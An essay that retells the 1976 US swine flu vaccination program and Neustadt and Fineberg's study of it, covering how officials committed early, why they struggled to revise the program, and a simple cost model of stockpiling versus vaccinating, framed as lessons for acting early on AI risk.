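# Lessons of "The Swine Flu Affair" for Acting Early on AI Risk

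## The 1976 vaccination program and the study of it

The National Influenza Immunization Program was the US federal government's 1976 campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. President Gerald Ford announced it on 24 March, after a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at an Army base in New Jersey and killed one. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in eleven weeks. On 16 December the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), which ran the program, suspended it to investigate a possible link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can paralyze and sometimes kill. Mass vaccination did not resume, and the epidemic that officials had feared never came.

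The best-known account of the episode is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that HEW itself commissioned in 1977. *The Swine Flu Affair* reconstructs how the government made the decision and why officials found it so hard to revise. The officials had to decide whether to act against a possible catastrophe before anyone could say how likely it was. Governments and AI companies face the same kind of choice today.

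### The outbreak at Fort Dix

Fort Dix, in south-central New Jersey, was a training center for Army recruits. It had almost emptied for Christmas and filled again in the first days of January 1976, to about 19,000 people. Roughly a third were recruits in basic training, according to Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*. *Wagers and Unexpected Outcomes*, by the historian Dehner (2012), describes these men as living eight to a room, short of sleep, and confined to barracks for their first two weeks. Respiratory infections spread easily in such conditions, and by mid-January many recruits were ill.

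The base's chief of preventive medicine, Colonel Joseph Bartley, suspected adenovirus, a common cause of mild flu-like illness. Martin Goldfield, New Jersey's chief epidemiologist, bet him that it was influenza. Bartley sent 19 throat samples to the state laboratory at the end of January to settle the bet, and Goldfield won. Most of the influenza samples were A/Victoria, the strain then circulating widely. The laboratory could not identify a few of the others, so Goldfield sent them to the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta, the federal agency that tracks epidemics.

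On 4 February Private David Lewis, a 19-year-old recruit, had orders to stay in his bunk but joined his unit on a five-mile march to the shooting range. He collapsed on the way back and died. A sample taken after his death contained the same unknown virus. On 12 February CDC's laboratory chief reported that the virus in four of the soldiers, including Lewis, was swine flu.

Scientists believed that a swine flu virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, to which Neustadt and Fineberg attribute some 20 million deaths worldwide and 500,000 in the United States, many of them among healthy young adults. Viruses of this type kept infecting people for about a decade afterwards and then, as far as anyone knew, were confined almost entirely to pigs. The Fort Dix virus had similar antigens, the surface proteins that the immune system learns to recognize. Hardly anyone under 50 would therefore have antibodies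 against it, and immunity to A/Victoria would not help. The resemblance did not show how deadly the new virus was. Virologists had no laboratory test for that, and the swine viruses of the 1920s had been mild.

CDC called an emergency meeting for 14 February with the Army, the Food and Drug Administration, the National Institutes of Health and the state of New Jersey. They agreed to look for more cases and to keep the finding quiet until they had more data. But CDC feared leaks and held a press conference on 19 February. Reporters asked about 1918, and the next day the *New York Times* reported on its front page that the 1918 virus might return.

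### What officials knew in March 1976

By 10 March, when CDC's outside advisers met to consider a vaccine, investigators had concluded that the virus had passed from person to person, because they found no sign that the recruits had been near pigs. It had put 13 soldiers in hospital and killed one. Many more had caught it without falling seriously ill. The Army estimated from blood tests that it had infected as many as 500 recruits, which was the figure officials had at the time. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, a 2006 account by two of the CDC officials who had run the program, gives a lower figure of more than 200.

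They had also failed to find the virus anywhere else. Goldfield's staff tested every reported flu case in the towns around the base and found only A/Victoria. The Army found no swine flu at its other camps, and the World Health Organization learned of none abroad. State epidemiologists found scattered cases in Pennsylvania, Virginia and Mississippi, but with one doubtful exception, those patients had been in contact with pigs. Even at Fort Dix, A/Victoria had become the dominant strain.

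March is the last month of the flu season in the Northern Hemisphere, so it was unclear whether the virus had died out or was spreading unnoticed and would return in the autumn. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, there was no evidence then for or against a coming pandemic, and no earlier outbreak like Fort Dix to compare it with. The paper also reports that nobody at the advisers' meeting equated the new virus with the 1918 virus, although the press was speculating freely about the connection.

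Specialists filled gaps in the data with theories. Many expected a pandemic about once a decade, after each major change in the virus's surface proteins. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected influenza researchers, had argued in the *New York Times* on 13 February that pandemics came every eleven years (1946, 1957, 1968) and that the country should prepare for the next one without delay. Three dates are weak evidence for a cycle, and Neustadt and Fineberg cite a historical review covering 250 years in which the gaps between definite pandemics ran from 10 to 49 years. But specialists noticed that the Fort Dix virus had appeared close to when a new strain was due under the theory.

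### From announcement to suspension

The proposal for a national program passed through four men on its way from Atlanta to the White House:

- David Sencer, a physician, had directed CDC for about ten years. He proposed the program.
- Theodore Cooper, a heart surgeon by training, was HEW's Assistant Secretary for Health and Sencer's superior.
- David Mathews, the Secretary of HEW, had left the presidency of the University of Alabama for the department only the previous August.
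- Gerald Ford, the president, was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination that spring.

Sencer finished a memorandum recommending mass vaccination on 13 March, three days after the advisers' meeting. Ford first heard of the idea on 15 March and discussed it with Mathews, Cooper and his own staff on 22 March. On 24 March he put it to a group of scientists, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. That afternoon, in *Remarks Announcing the National Swine Flu Immunization Program*, Ford told reporters that he was asking Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States," and that no one knew exactly how serious the threat could be.

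Congress approved the money quickly. The House passed the bill on 5 April by 354 votes to 12, and the Senate passed it on 9 April by 61 to 7. Ford signed it on 15 April and promised in *Remarks Upon Signing Emergency Appropriations Legislation* to make the vaccine available to every American by the end of the year.

Under the plan, four drug companies would grow the vaccine in hens' eggs, the federal government would buy it, and state health departments would organize the injections with help from private doctors. CDC would watch for outbreaks and side effects. Officials hoped to start in July and finish before winter. Nothing like this had been tried on such a scale, and the schedule soon slipped. Field trials began in April with about 3,000 volunteers. By late June they had shown that a single dose worked for adults, but had not identified an acceptable dose for children. A dispute over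 who would pay for injuries from the vaccine then held up the program until 12 August, when Ford signed a law directing such claims to the federal government.

The first shots came on 1 October, and more than a million people had one within ten days. On 11 October three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Pittsburgh's county and nine states halted their vaccinations. Laboratory tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine, and Ford and his family had their shots on television on 14 October. Most of the states that had stopped soon resumed. Weekly vaccinations rose from 2.4 million during the Pittsburgh scare to 6.4 million in the second week of November, then fell to 2.3 million a month later. Hardly any of those vaccinated were children. In mid-November CDC's advisers chose two doses of one type of vaccine for healthy children,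 but the remaining stock would cover only 4 million of the country's 57 million children.

Coverage varied widely from place to place. Neustadt and Fineberg report that some small states vaccinated 80 percent of their adults while other places reached no more than 10 percent. Houston vaccinated a tenth of its adults and San Antonio, in the same state, nearly a third. Neustadt and Fineberg could not explain the differences, but suspected that they depended largely on whether somebody in the local health department believed in the threat. They put the national total at more than 40 million civilians, while Dehner gives more than 42 million and Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, 43 million. That is about one American in five, which was far short of Ford's goal but twice as many as any earlier influenza campaign had reached in a season.

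By mid-December officials had evidence that hadn't been available in March. The Southern Hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak. CDC had followed up reports of swine flu from Manila and Taiwan in July and found them false. In the United States, a surveillance system far better than any before it had detected one infection with no direct link to pigs, in a man in Concordia, Missouri, and investigators found no sign that he had passed it on. They traced other infections, in Wisconsin, to sick pigs. The northern flu season still had about three months to run, so an epidemic remained possible, but the case for expecting one was much weaker than in the spring. Officials also now had to weigh a statistical association between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome. On 16 December Sencer recommended a suspension, Cooper and Mathews took the recommendation to Ford at lunchtime, and Ford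 agreed. Two weeks later Ford told reporters that he still thought the March decision had been right.

### Califano's decision and the study

Ford had lost the November election to Jimmy Carter. Carter's Secretary of HEW was Joseph Califano, a Washington lawyer who had run domestic policy in Lyndon Johnson's White House. Within two weeks of taking office, Califano had to make a vaccine decision of his own.

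Manufacturers had produced two main versions of the vaccine, one against swine flu alone and a combined one, for the elderly and the chronically ill, against swine flu and A/Victoria. Neither could be used after the program was suspended in December. At the end of January 1977, A/Victoria broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the only A/Victoria vaccine available was in the combined doses. Califano could not release it without also releasing swine flu vaccine, and nobody could tell him which component, if either, was responsible for the Guillain-Barré cases. He convened a special panel on 7 February, in a meeting open to the public and, by accident, to television cameras. The next day he followed its advice and released the combined vaccine for people at high risk, leaving the vaccine against swine flu alone in storage. A second panel, on 11 March, left swine flu out of its recommendations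 for the following winter. HEW officially ended the program that month, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

Califano had often had to decide matters he knew little about, but this decision bothered him. In his introduction to the study, he recalls knowing so little that he struggled to work out what to ask. He expected more such decisions, for example on recombinant DNA research, and wanted to know how far an official without scientific training should defer to experts who are themselves unsure, and how much public debate was possible beforehand. He remembered a report he had read as a young Pentagon official, in which Richard Neustadt explained to President Kennedy how canceling the Skybolt missile had led to a diplomatic crisis that nobody around the president had foreseen. In February 1977, Califano asked for a similar report on swine flu.

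Neustadt was a professor of government at Harvard who had worked in Truman's White House, advised Kennedy and Johnson, and written a well-known book on presidential power. Harvey Fineberg, his co-author and former student, was a physician with a degree in public policy who taught at Harvard's School of Public Health. They worked on the study part-time during the 1977–78 academic year, with two research assistants. They mainly studied federal decision-making from March 1976 to March 1977, then followed the unresolved policy questions for another year.

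Neustadt and Fineberg drew on official files, congressional hearings, press and television coverage, and many interviews with officials, scientists, drug and insurance executives, and journalists. They explain in their foreword that they tried to get at least three accounts of any meeting, and preferably five, from people who had been in the room. When one person had made a decision alone, they compared that person's account with the impressions of bystanders and any written record. They went through the evening news of all three television networks for the whole period. Four of the principal participants came to Harvard to criticize the first draft.

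Neustadt and Fineberg acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. They did not reach everyone, memories had shifted, and they were choosing among conflicting recollections when they already knew how the program had turned out. Many interviewees spoke only on condition of anonymity, so readers often cannot tell who is being quoted.

Califano was not a neutral client either. Neustadt and Fineberg themselves write that he came into office sharing a common Democratic view of the program as one more example of Republican ineptitude, and Sencer learned that he was losing his job in the same week that Califano took up the vaccine question. Califano says that he did not try to steer the study. Its text gives this some support, because Neustadt and Fineberg firmly reject the charge that party politics drove the program, even though that charge would have suited a Democratic administration.

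Neustadt and Fineberg wrote first for Califano, and then for anyone in his position who might later face a similar decision. He had asked for lessons, not a history or a list of culprits, but they wrote mostly narrative because they thought outsiders would miss the lessons without understanding why the affair had been so painful for the people involved. Ten chapters cover the events, two more cover the aftermath and their reflections, and the appendices contain a chronology, several original documents and a list of questions for officials to ask at the next influenza threat.

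HEW published the study in 1978. A revised version appeared in 1983 as *The Epidemic That Never Was*, and in 2009 Fineberg issued an electronic edition of the original text with a few misprints corrected. Dehner calls the study a touchstone for any discussion of the program but leaves open whether it was fair to the people it describes. Arthur Silverstein wrote *Pure Politics and Impure Science* to rebut the study.

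## How several decisions were made as one

Neustadt and Fineberg open their study with seven features of the decision-making behind the program. In paraphrase:

- Specialists put too much confidence in theories that rested on little evidence.
- Several people had personal agendas that happened to point the same way, which strengthened their conviction.
- Health professionals were zealous in getting their lay superiors to do what they themselves thought right.
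- Officials committed themselves prematurely, deciding more than they had to decide at the time.
- They did not set out the uncertainties in a way that would help them reconsider.
- Nobody questioned the scientific reasoning, or the practical prospects of the program, hard enough.
- Officials paid too little attention to the press and to the long-term credibility of their institutions.

The failure to prepare for reconsideration and the mishandling of the press did most of their harm later in 1976. The other features help explain how, between 10 and 24 March, a shared view that a pandemic was possible led the president to promise vaccine for everyone.

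### The advisers' meeting

Every year a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, recommended which flu vaccines manufacturers should make. The panel was formally independent, but Sencer had a large say in its membership, supplied its staff and chaired its meeting on 10 March. The members were under time pressure because manufacturers had just finished the next winter's vaccine and would normally have slaughtered the roosters that fertilized the eggs. After that, manufacturers could not have resumed production for several months, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*.

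The members agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance between 2 and 20 percent, though hindsight may have lowered these figures, because the interviews took place after the epidemic had failed to appear. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Nobody argued for a number at the meeting, because they regarded such figures as personal judgment and not as science. Some weeks later, several of them gave estimates anonymously to three researchers writing an academic paper on the decision, and resented having to do even that.

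Reuel Stallones, dean of public health at the University of Texas, summed up the consensus. As Sencer remembered it, Stallones argued that the new strain passed between people, that every earlier new strain had led to a pandemic, and that for the first time there was both the knowledge and the time to vaccinate everyone. "If we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice," he concluded. But the claim about earlier strains rested on very few cases. Virologists had been able to isolate flu viruses only since the 1930s, and the only major changes of strain they all agreed on before 1976 were those of 1957 and 1968. They had also seen a few new strains infect people and then fail to spread.

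A second theory made the Fort Dix virus look even more like the expected pandemic. Some researchers believed that flu viruses had a limited set of surface proteins, each of which returned once enough people had been born without immunity to it. In 1973, two of them had predicted that a swine-type virus would return between about 1985 and 1991. In *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, Fineberg attributed this kind of overconfidence to the fact that major flu pandemics come only about three times a century, so scientists see few of them and have a long time to theorize about each one.

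Many of those involved also had reasons of their own to welcome a large program. Kilbourne wanted to show the country the value of preventive medicine. Stallones wanted recognition for epidemiology, which he thought had lost out to molecular biology. Higher up in government, Cooper had been looking for ways to interest the public in immunization, and his father, a doctor, had told him terrible stories about the 1918 flu. None of this was dishonest, but it left few people with a motive to look for flaws in the plan.

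Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington's public health school, raised doubts. He believed doctors should be slow to put foreign material into the human body, especially into 200 million bodies. He favored making the vaccine but stockpiling it until there was more evidence of an epidemic. He also expected people to cooperate once they could see the danger, so if flu struck Denver, Seattle would vaccinate quickly. Alexander spoke so mildly that some members barely remembered his remarks. Goldfield, the New Jersey epidemiologist, also wanted to separate making the vaccine from giving it. Sencer, who was chairing, did not press either man to elaborate.

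Sencer and his staff had discussed stockpiling the day before and rejected it. The vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, while flu made people ill within days of infection. Airline passengers could carry the virus across the country, which officials called "jet spread," before clinics, doctors and volunteers had organized themselves. Either Harry Meyer, who was responsible for vaccine licensing, or John Seal, of the National Institutes of Health, also warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

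According to the minutes, the committee agreed that production should go ahead and that officials should develop a plan for administering the vaccine. Everyone present whom Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed agreed that the committee went no further. In *Reflections*, however, Sencer and his colleague J. Donald Millar, who ran the program at CDC, write that the committee recommended launching an immunization program. The minutes are better evidence than a recollection thirty years later, and they leave open whether anyone should receive the vaccine before a second outbreak.

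### Sencer's memorandum

Sencer closed that question in a nine-page memorandum he wrote with an aide over the next three days. It was formally a message from Cooper to Mathews, but Sencer intended it to reach Ford. He began with a list of facts, the second being that the new virus was related to the one blamed for 450,000 American deaths in 1918–19. He then stated his assumptions: there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter, it would be politically unacceptable to plan for less than full coverage, and the situation was "go or no go."

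He then set out four options, which Neustadt and Fineberg reproduce in an appendix:

| Option | What the federal government would do | New federal money | Main objections Sencer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Leave supply and demand to manufacturers, states and the public | None | Congress and the public would expect action; unnecessary spending was more tolerable than unnecessary deaths |
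| Minimum response | Encourage production for everyone, but buy vaccine only for 58 million federal beneficiaries | Up to $40 million | Manufacturers might not make enough; the poor and the old would miss out; coverage would reach only about half the population |
| Government program | Buy vaccine for everyone and supply it only through public health departments | $190 million | High cost; no use of private doctors |
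| Combined approach | Buy vaccine for everyone and use both public clinics and private doctors | $134 million | High cost; some people might have a second, needless shot |

Sencer recommended the combined approach. Neustadt and Fineberg regard the other three as options written for the reader to reject, a common device in government. A more serious problem is that the list gave Mathews and Ford no option to stockpile, that is, to make enough vaccine for everyone and then wait. Sencer and Millar recall the options in a different order in *Reflections*, but their list also omits stockpiling. Sencer also did not list side effects as an objection to the plan he preferred.

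The memorandum was also hard to refuse. It put on record that the government's own experts had warned of a possible catastrophe and that there was still time to prevent it. If Ford turned them down and the memorandum leaked, he would seem to have put money ahead of lives. One participant in the White House discussions called it "a gun to our head." Sencer's associates doubted he meant it that way and thought he was making the strongest case he could. Neustadt and Fineberg still criticize him. In their view, he thought it was his job to make his elected and appointed superiors do the right thing, when he should have laid out the evidence and let them judge.

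### From "possible" to "will"

Sencer took the memorandum to Washington on 15 March. Cooper was in Cairo, so his deputy, James Dickson, described the danger at Mathews's morning staff meeting, where the discussion turned to stories about 1918. When Mathews asked for the probability of an epidemic, Dickson answered, "Unknown." Dickson could tell from Mathews's face that the decision was almost made.

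Mathews later explained that he took "unknown" to mean more than zero, which was enough for action if there was time to act. He thought no politician could tell voters after an epidemic that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2 or 5 percent. So he would probably have acted even if he had been given a numerical estimate of the risk, though the estimate might have affected how much he thought he had to do.

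Later that morning Mathews wrote to James Lynn, the budget director, that the 1918 virus appeared to be returning and that, according to projections, it "will kill one million Americans in 1976." Five days earlier, most of the advisers had privately thought an epidemic unlikely. Mathews had also treated two separate questions as one: whether the virus would spread and how deadly it would be. If the virus had a 2 percent chance of spreading and, once it spread, a 2 percent chance of being as deadly as in 1918, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500. Sencer and Millar write in *Reflections* that CDC had deliberately underemphasized 1918. Yet Sencer had mentioned it near the top of his memorandum and left his readers to guess the chance of severe disease.

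The word "possible" made these jumps easier. Fineberg told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization that people call an event possible whether its odds are one in ten or one in a million. An official who hears only "possible" cannot tell whether the danger has grown or shrunk, or whether two experts who use the word agree on the odds.

The White House did little to correct the impression. Ford had no science adviser at the time. Lynn's staff suspected CDC of exaggerating but could not judge the virology, so they mostly questioned the cost. In a list of uncertainties for Ford's meeting on 22 March, they did ask what the contrary scientific argument was. But in one question they drafted for him to put to Mathews, they took the specialists' shakiest theory as a premise, asking about the chance of an epidemic "given the 10-year cycle of epidemics."

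James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, asked HEW whether the government could order the vaccine immediately and decide later how to distribute it. Someone there told him that the spread of flu by jet travel ruled this out, and he dropped the matter. Paul O'Neill, Lynn's deputy, saw no reason to make a busy president decide twice. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the military to work out how to vaccinate the country in two to four weeks, which would have made stockpiling much safer, but nobody followed up.

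### Ford's meeting with the scientists

On 22 March Ford's advisers warned him that he could not win politically. He would look alarmist if no epidemic came, and if one did, anything he had done would seem too little. Cooper would not give him a probability, except once, when he offered "one to 99." Ford was inclined to go ahead but asked to hear first from the best scientists or, as others remembered it, from a full spectrum of scientific opinion.

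Cavanaugh drew up the guest list with Cooper, who consulted Sencer and Meyer. The list included Kilbourne, Stallones, Salk and Sabin. Cavanaugh counted on the rivalry between Salk and Sabin to expose any weakness in the plan. He had never heard of Alexander, and the others did not suggest him. The night before the meeting, Sencer phoned Stallones to tell him when he would speak and what Ford would ask.

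On the afternoon of 24 March, Ford asked everyone at the table for their views, then called for a show of hands. Every hand went up. He asked for objections and got a long silence. He then offered to hear doubts in private and waited in the Oval Office for a few minutes before announcing the program. Ford seems to have sincerely wanted advice, but most of the guests whom Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed had assumed that he had already decided and that the meeting was staged. One of them later regretted not telling Ford that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real. The show of hands was therefore poor evidence that scientists agreed. That evening CBS, whose sources included experts at CDC, reported that some doctors and health officials privately thought the program premature.

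### Three decisions with different deadlines

Ford had approved three things: developing a vaccine, producing it in quantity and administering it to the whole population. To develop it, scientists had to prepare a strain that grew well in eggs and then test the product. Manufacturers needed eggs to produce it in time, and the deadline for securing them was about two weeks away. The decision on whether to administer it could wait much longer. Sencer planned for vaccination to run from September to November, so officials could have ordered the vaccine and had the states draw up plans while they watched the Southern Hemisphere's winter.

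This is what Neustadt and Fineberg mean by premature commitment. Fineberg still considered it the "fundamental strategic flaw" when he spoke to the Bulletin of the World Health Organization in 2009. The risk that air travel would spread the flu quickly was a reason to vaccinate in the autumn without waiting for an outbreak, but it does not answer the criticism, because officials could have weighed it in August with five more months of evidence.

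Sencer had a practical reason to combine the decisions. If he came back for approval in the summer, he would face a hostile budget office and a White House in the middle of an election campaign. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that he could have dealt with this by agreeing in advance on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. States might also not have prepared seriously without a firm commitment from Washington. But even with that commitment, skeptical states were still unprepared six months after Ford's announcement.

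### When waiting is the better choice

Suppose that the vaccine already exists and officials must choose between administering it now and keeping it until an epidemic begins. Production costs are the same either way, so they don't affect the choice. Let *p* be the chance of an epidemic, *C* the expense of administering the vaccine plus the harm from its side effects, *L* the loss that immediate vaccination would prevent, and *f* the share of that loss that officials could still prevent if they waited.

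Vaccinating now costs *C* whether or not an epidemic comes. Waiting costs nothing if there is no epidemic. If there is one, officials pay *C* after all and also suffer the part of the loss that they are too late to prevent, (1 − *f*)*L*. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p*[*C* + (1 − *f*)*L*], and stockpiling is better when

(1 − *p*)*C* > *p*(1 − *f*)*L*.

The left side is the expected saving from not vaccinating people needlessly, and the right side is the expected harm from starting late. In an invented example, *p* is 10 percent, *C* is 100 units and *L* is 2,000 units.

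| Share still preventable after waiting (*f*) | Expected cost of vaccinating now | Expected cost of stockpiling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 50 |
| 55% | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 100 | 150 |

Stockpiling is better if waiting preserves more than 55 percent of the benefit, and vaccinating at once is better if it preserves less. Alexander and Sencer were in effect disagreeing about *f*, but the answer also depends heavily on *p*. With the same *C* and *L*, stockpiling is better at a 2 percent chance of an epidemic even if waiting loses the whole benefit. At 20 percent, it is better only if waiting preserves more than 80 percent of the benefit. The advisers' private estimates covered that range, so they could all agree that a pandemic was possible even though their estimates supported opposite policies.

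Stallones explained his reasoning to Neustadt and Fineberg with a table of four outcomes. Public health suffered avoidable harm in only one of them, an epidemic without a program. A program without an epidemic counted as no harm. That amounts to setting *C* at zero, which makes immediate vaccination the better choice whenever waiting could do any harm.

In May, after the decision, CDC's staff analyzed how a stockpile would perform. Their analysis, which Neustadt and Fineberg also reprint, gives a rough idea of *f*. They estimated that restarting the program and vaccinating 160 million people would take at least 9 to 11 weeks, and that the last people vaccinated would need two more weeks to become immune. In 1957 and 1968, flu had reached a third of the states 10 to 12 weeks after laboratories first isolated the virus, and had peaked after 14 or 15 weeks. The staff concluded that a stockpile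 would be too slow to stop an epidemic before it reached a third of the states, and rejected the idea.

The staff's figures are less unfavorable to stockpiling than their conclusion. On this timetable, most people would have been immune before the peak, and a stockpile could have prevented much of the harm. The staff also acknowledged that the 1957 and 1968 viruses might have spread faster than swine flu would. But they had used minimum times and left out the delay in confirming an outbreak. Even at the actual program's busiest weekly rate, 160 million vaccinations would have taken 25 weeks. A visible epidemic would have brought people in for vaccination faster, as Alexander expected, but nobody can say how much faster.

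### The case for overreacting

In *Reflections*, Sencer and Millar defend the program by arguing that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. They put the program's direct cost at $137 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of a pandemic. They also point out that in 1918 an Army base, Fort Riley, had an outbreak in April but disease was not widespread until late summer, so a quiet spring in 1976 proved little about whether a pandemic was coming.

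This argument is strong when the possible loss is very large. If *L* in the example were ten times greater, then even at a 2 percent chance of an epidemic, waiting would have to preserve about three-quarters of the benefit to be worthwhile. But much of what Sencer and Millar say supports making the vaccine rather than administering it. About $100 million of the original budget was for the vaccine itself, and a stockpile would have required that spending too. CDC's staff thought that holding the vaccine for a year would add only $7–8 million. A slow start like that of 1918 is a reason to have vaccine ready by late summer. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin immunizing on the evidence from Fort Dix alone deserves "serious question and debate."

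*WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) compares the American course with the more cautious one taken by the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's experts met in Geneva on 7 and 8 April with almost the same evidence that Ford's advisers had. The main addition was a British experiment in which six volunteers caught the virus and none fell seriously ill, but the virus had probably weakened while growing in eggs. They recommended close surveillance, and their first option for countries that made a vaccine was to store it in bulk. Walter Dowdle, CDC's laboratory chief, helped draft the recommendation and later told Dehner that he had fully agreed with it.

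WHO's response may not show that it judged the risk better. Dehner argues that it had little choice, because most of its members could not have vaccinated their populations anyway. Britain's main manufacturer made just over a million doses a year and could perhaps have made three million in an emergency. The experts also feared that countries without enough ordinary vaccine would turn to unstable live-virus vaccines. Dehner thinks these limits led the experts to understate the danger, much as critics say that America's ability to vaccinate everyone led its officials to overstate it. If a pandemic had come, he argues, WHO's patchy surveillance would have detected it too late, and even countries with vaccine stockpiles would have struggled to distribute them.

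That is a serious objection to relying on a stockpile, but it applies less to the United States, which had the factories, better surveillance and months to organize delivery. The defense of overreaction justifies the government's decisions in March to develop the vaccine, buy it and prepare the states to deliver it quickly, but not its promise that month to vaccinate everyone. Whether to start in October without a second outbreak was a closer question, and the answer depended on estimates of *p* and *f* that officials had never shown Ford. Sabin, who had stood beside Ford at the announcement, wrote in the *New York Times* that November that going ahead in March had been justifiable, but that he now favored a stockpile.

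## Why the program was hard to revise

When Ford made his promise on 24 March, he did not say what would lead him to scale the program back. As the months passed without swine flu, officials had less reason to expect an epidemic, but they had never agreed on when to reconsider the program.

Other commitments followed. Congress appropriated the money in April, the states began writing plans, and health professionals expected one another to support the decision. Goldfield attacked the program at CDC's 2 April meeting with state health officials, and all three television networks put him on the news. A senior epidemiologist told him he had some good points but it was time to "close ranks." Neustadt and Fineberg report that two years later his colleagues still hadn't forgiven him.

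The government found it easier to change its contracts than its promise of mass vaccination. On 13 August, the day after Ford signed the law on injury claims, CDC's contract officers halved the number of doses that the government guaranteed to buy, from 100 million to 50 million, and set 3 December as the last delivery date. The manufacturers protested, and Ford said the program "damn well better run right." Cooper, who had told Congress that he wanted to reach 95 percent of Americans, overruled Sencer and extended the deadline to 15 January. The parties did not sign the formal purchase contracts until August 1977, and one was still unsigned that September, according to *The Swine Flu Program* (Ahart, 1977), testimony on behalf of Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

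Sencer and Millar defend the program but accept part of this criticism. They write that making it a presidential initiative made it harder to modify or stop.

### June: vaccine for children

On 21 and 22 June about 200 people met in Bethesda, Maryland, to hear the results of the field trials. Officials had planned on one dose per person, mainly because they doubted they could arrange to vaccinate children twice. Several outside scientists had asked in March for a test of two doses, but the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which ran the trials, did not include one. The trials showed that one dose of "whole" vaccine, made from intact virus, protected people under 18 but gave many of them reactions ranging from sore arms to high fever. One dose of "split" vaccine, made from virus that had been broken up, was milder but did not protect them.

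A second dose was the obvious remedy, but it required new trials and more vaccine than the manufacturers could make in time. One participant told Neustadt and Fineberg that in June the advisers and officials understood children would go without vaccine unless an epidemic broke out. They did not say so publicly because they thought Americans expected vaccination to include children. Nobody withdrew Ford's promise to vaccinate every child, even though it had failed in practice.

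Sabin had asked for the meeting to discuss stockpiling as well. He pointed out that swine flu had not appeared anywhere since Fort Dix, and that children, the main spreaders of earlier pandemics, would now be unprotected anyway. He wanted to train volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area within a day or two of an outbreak. Sencer and his assistant director, William Foege, replied that the virus would spread too fast. State officials added that their plans were too far along to overhaul.

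Stallones had by then talked to Alexander, whose caution impressed him, but he found the state officials' argument compelling, and a clear majority of the advisers reaffirmed mass vaccination. Three months of preparation had become a reason to continue. The advisers had argued about whether a stockpile would work. They had never recorded their March estimates of the danger, so they could not measure how far it had receded.

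### July: the insurers withdraw

A legal problem that CDC had raised before Fort Dix led to the next reassessment. In 1974, in *Reyes v. Wyeth*, a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 award to a baby who had developed polio after receiving a vaccine made by Wyeth. The company had put a printed warning in its cartons, and experts had testified that the vaccine was not the cause, but the court held that Wyeth had failed to warn adequately. CDC's staff feared that manufacturers would stop making vaccines. In January 1976 they proposed legislation on vaccine injuries, and Sencer and Millar recall that the proposal came back with a handwritten note saying "This is not a problem."

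When the program began, HEW's lawyers tried to solve the problem with a clause in the purchase contracts that made the government responsible for warning people. The manufacturers' lawyers said at every meeting that only legislation would be enough. The manufacturers' insurers worried less about losing cases than about the cost of handling them. If 200 million doses led to many groundless claims, the insurers would have to investigate each one and defend the manufacturers in court. They had no experience on which to base a price.

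HEW did not approach the insurers directly until June. On 25 June Leslie Cheek, of the American Insurance Association, told officials that every manufacturer's coverage would end five days later. The manufacturers kept making vaccine in bulk but refused to bottle it.

The dispute brought Mathews and Cooper to the White House on 19 July. Ford asked whether anything had changed since March in their assumptions about the disease. Cooper said that nothing had, and that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists felt that the odds were falling week by week, but calling the probability "unknown" left no way to express that decline. Ford decided to continue and told reporters that the program was "absolutely essential." Cooper had also sent the White House a paper with a wider range of options than Sencer's memorandum, but Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign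 that it influenced anyone.

Congress disliked the idea of protecting drug companies and insurers, and by the end of July a law to do so seemed unlikely. On 1 August, newspapers began reporting a deadly respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. CDC ruled it out on 5 August, but by then the bill was well advanced, and Ford signed it a week later. Under the law, the government would face the injury claims but could seek compensation from others in the program. *Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's study, suggests that without the Philadelphia outbreak Congress might still have been considering the bill in 1978.

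Some CDC staff had hoped that Congress would do nothing. They no longer expected a pandemic, and if Congress didn't act, the program would end without any of them having to propose ending it.

The first delivery of vaccine slipped from July to October, mainly because of the liability dispute. Ahart testified that the vaccine then available could cover only about 12 percent of the population. The delay gave officials nearly three more months of evidence about the virus, but they spent much of that time trying to save the program. Changing his mind would also have been more embarrassing for Ford after he had pressed Congress so publicly for the liability law.

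### Review points and Alexander's question

In June 1977, GAO recommended that when HEW had to act on very limited scientific data, it should set key points for formally re-evaluating the program. Sencer objected that HEW had already re-evaluated the swine flu program informally. He counted three reassessments in 1976: in June after the field trials, in July before Ford pressed Congress, and in December before the suspension.

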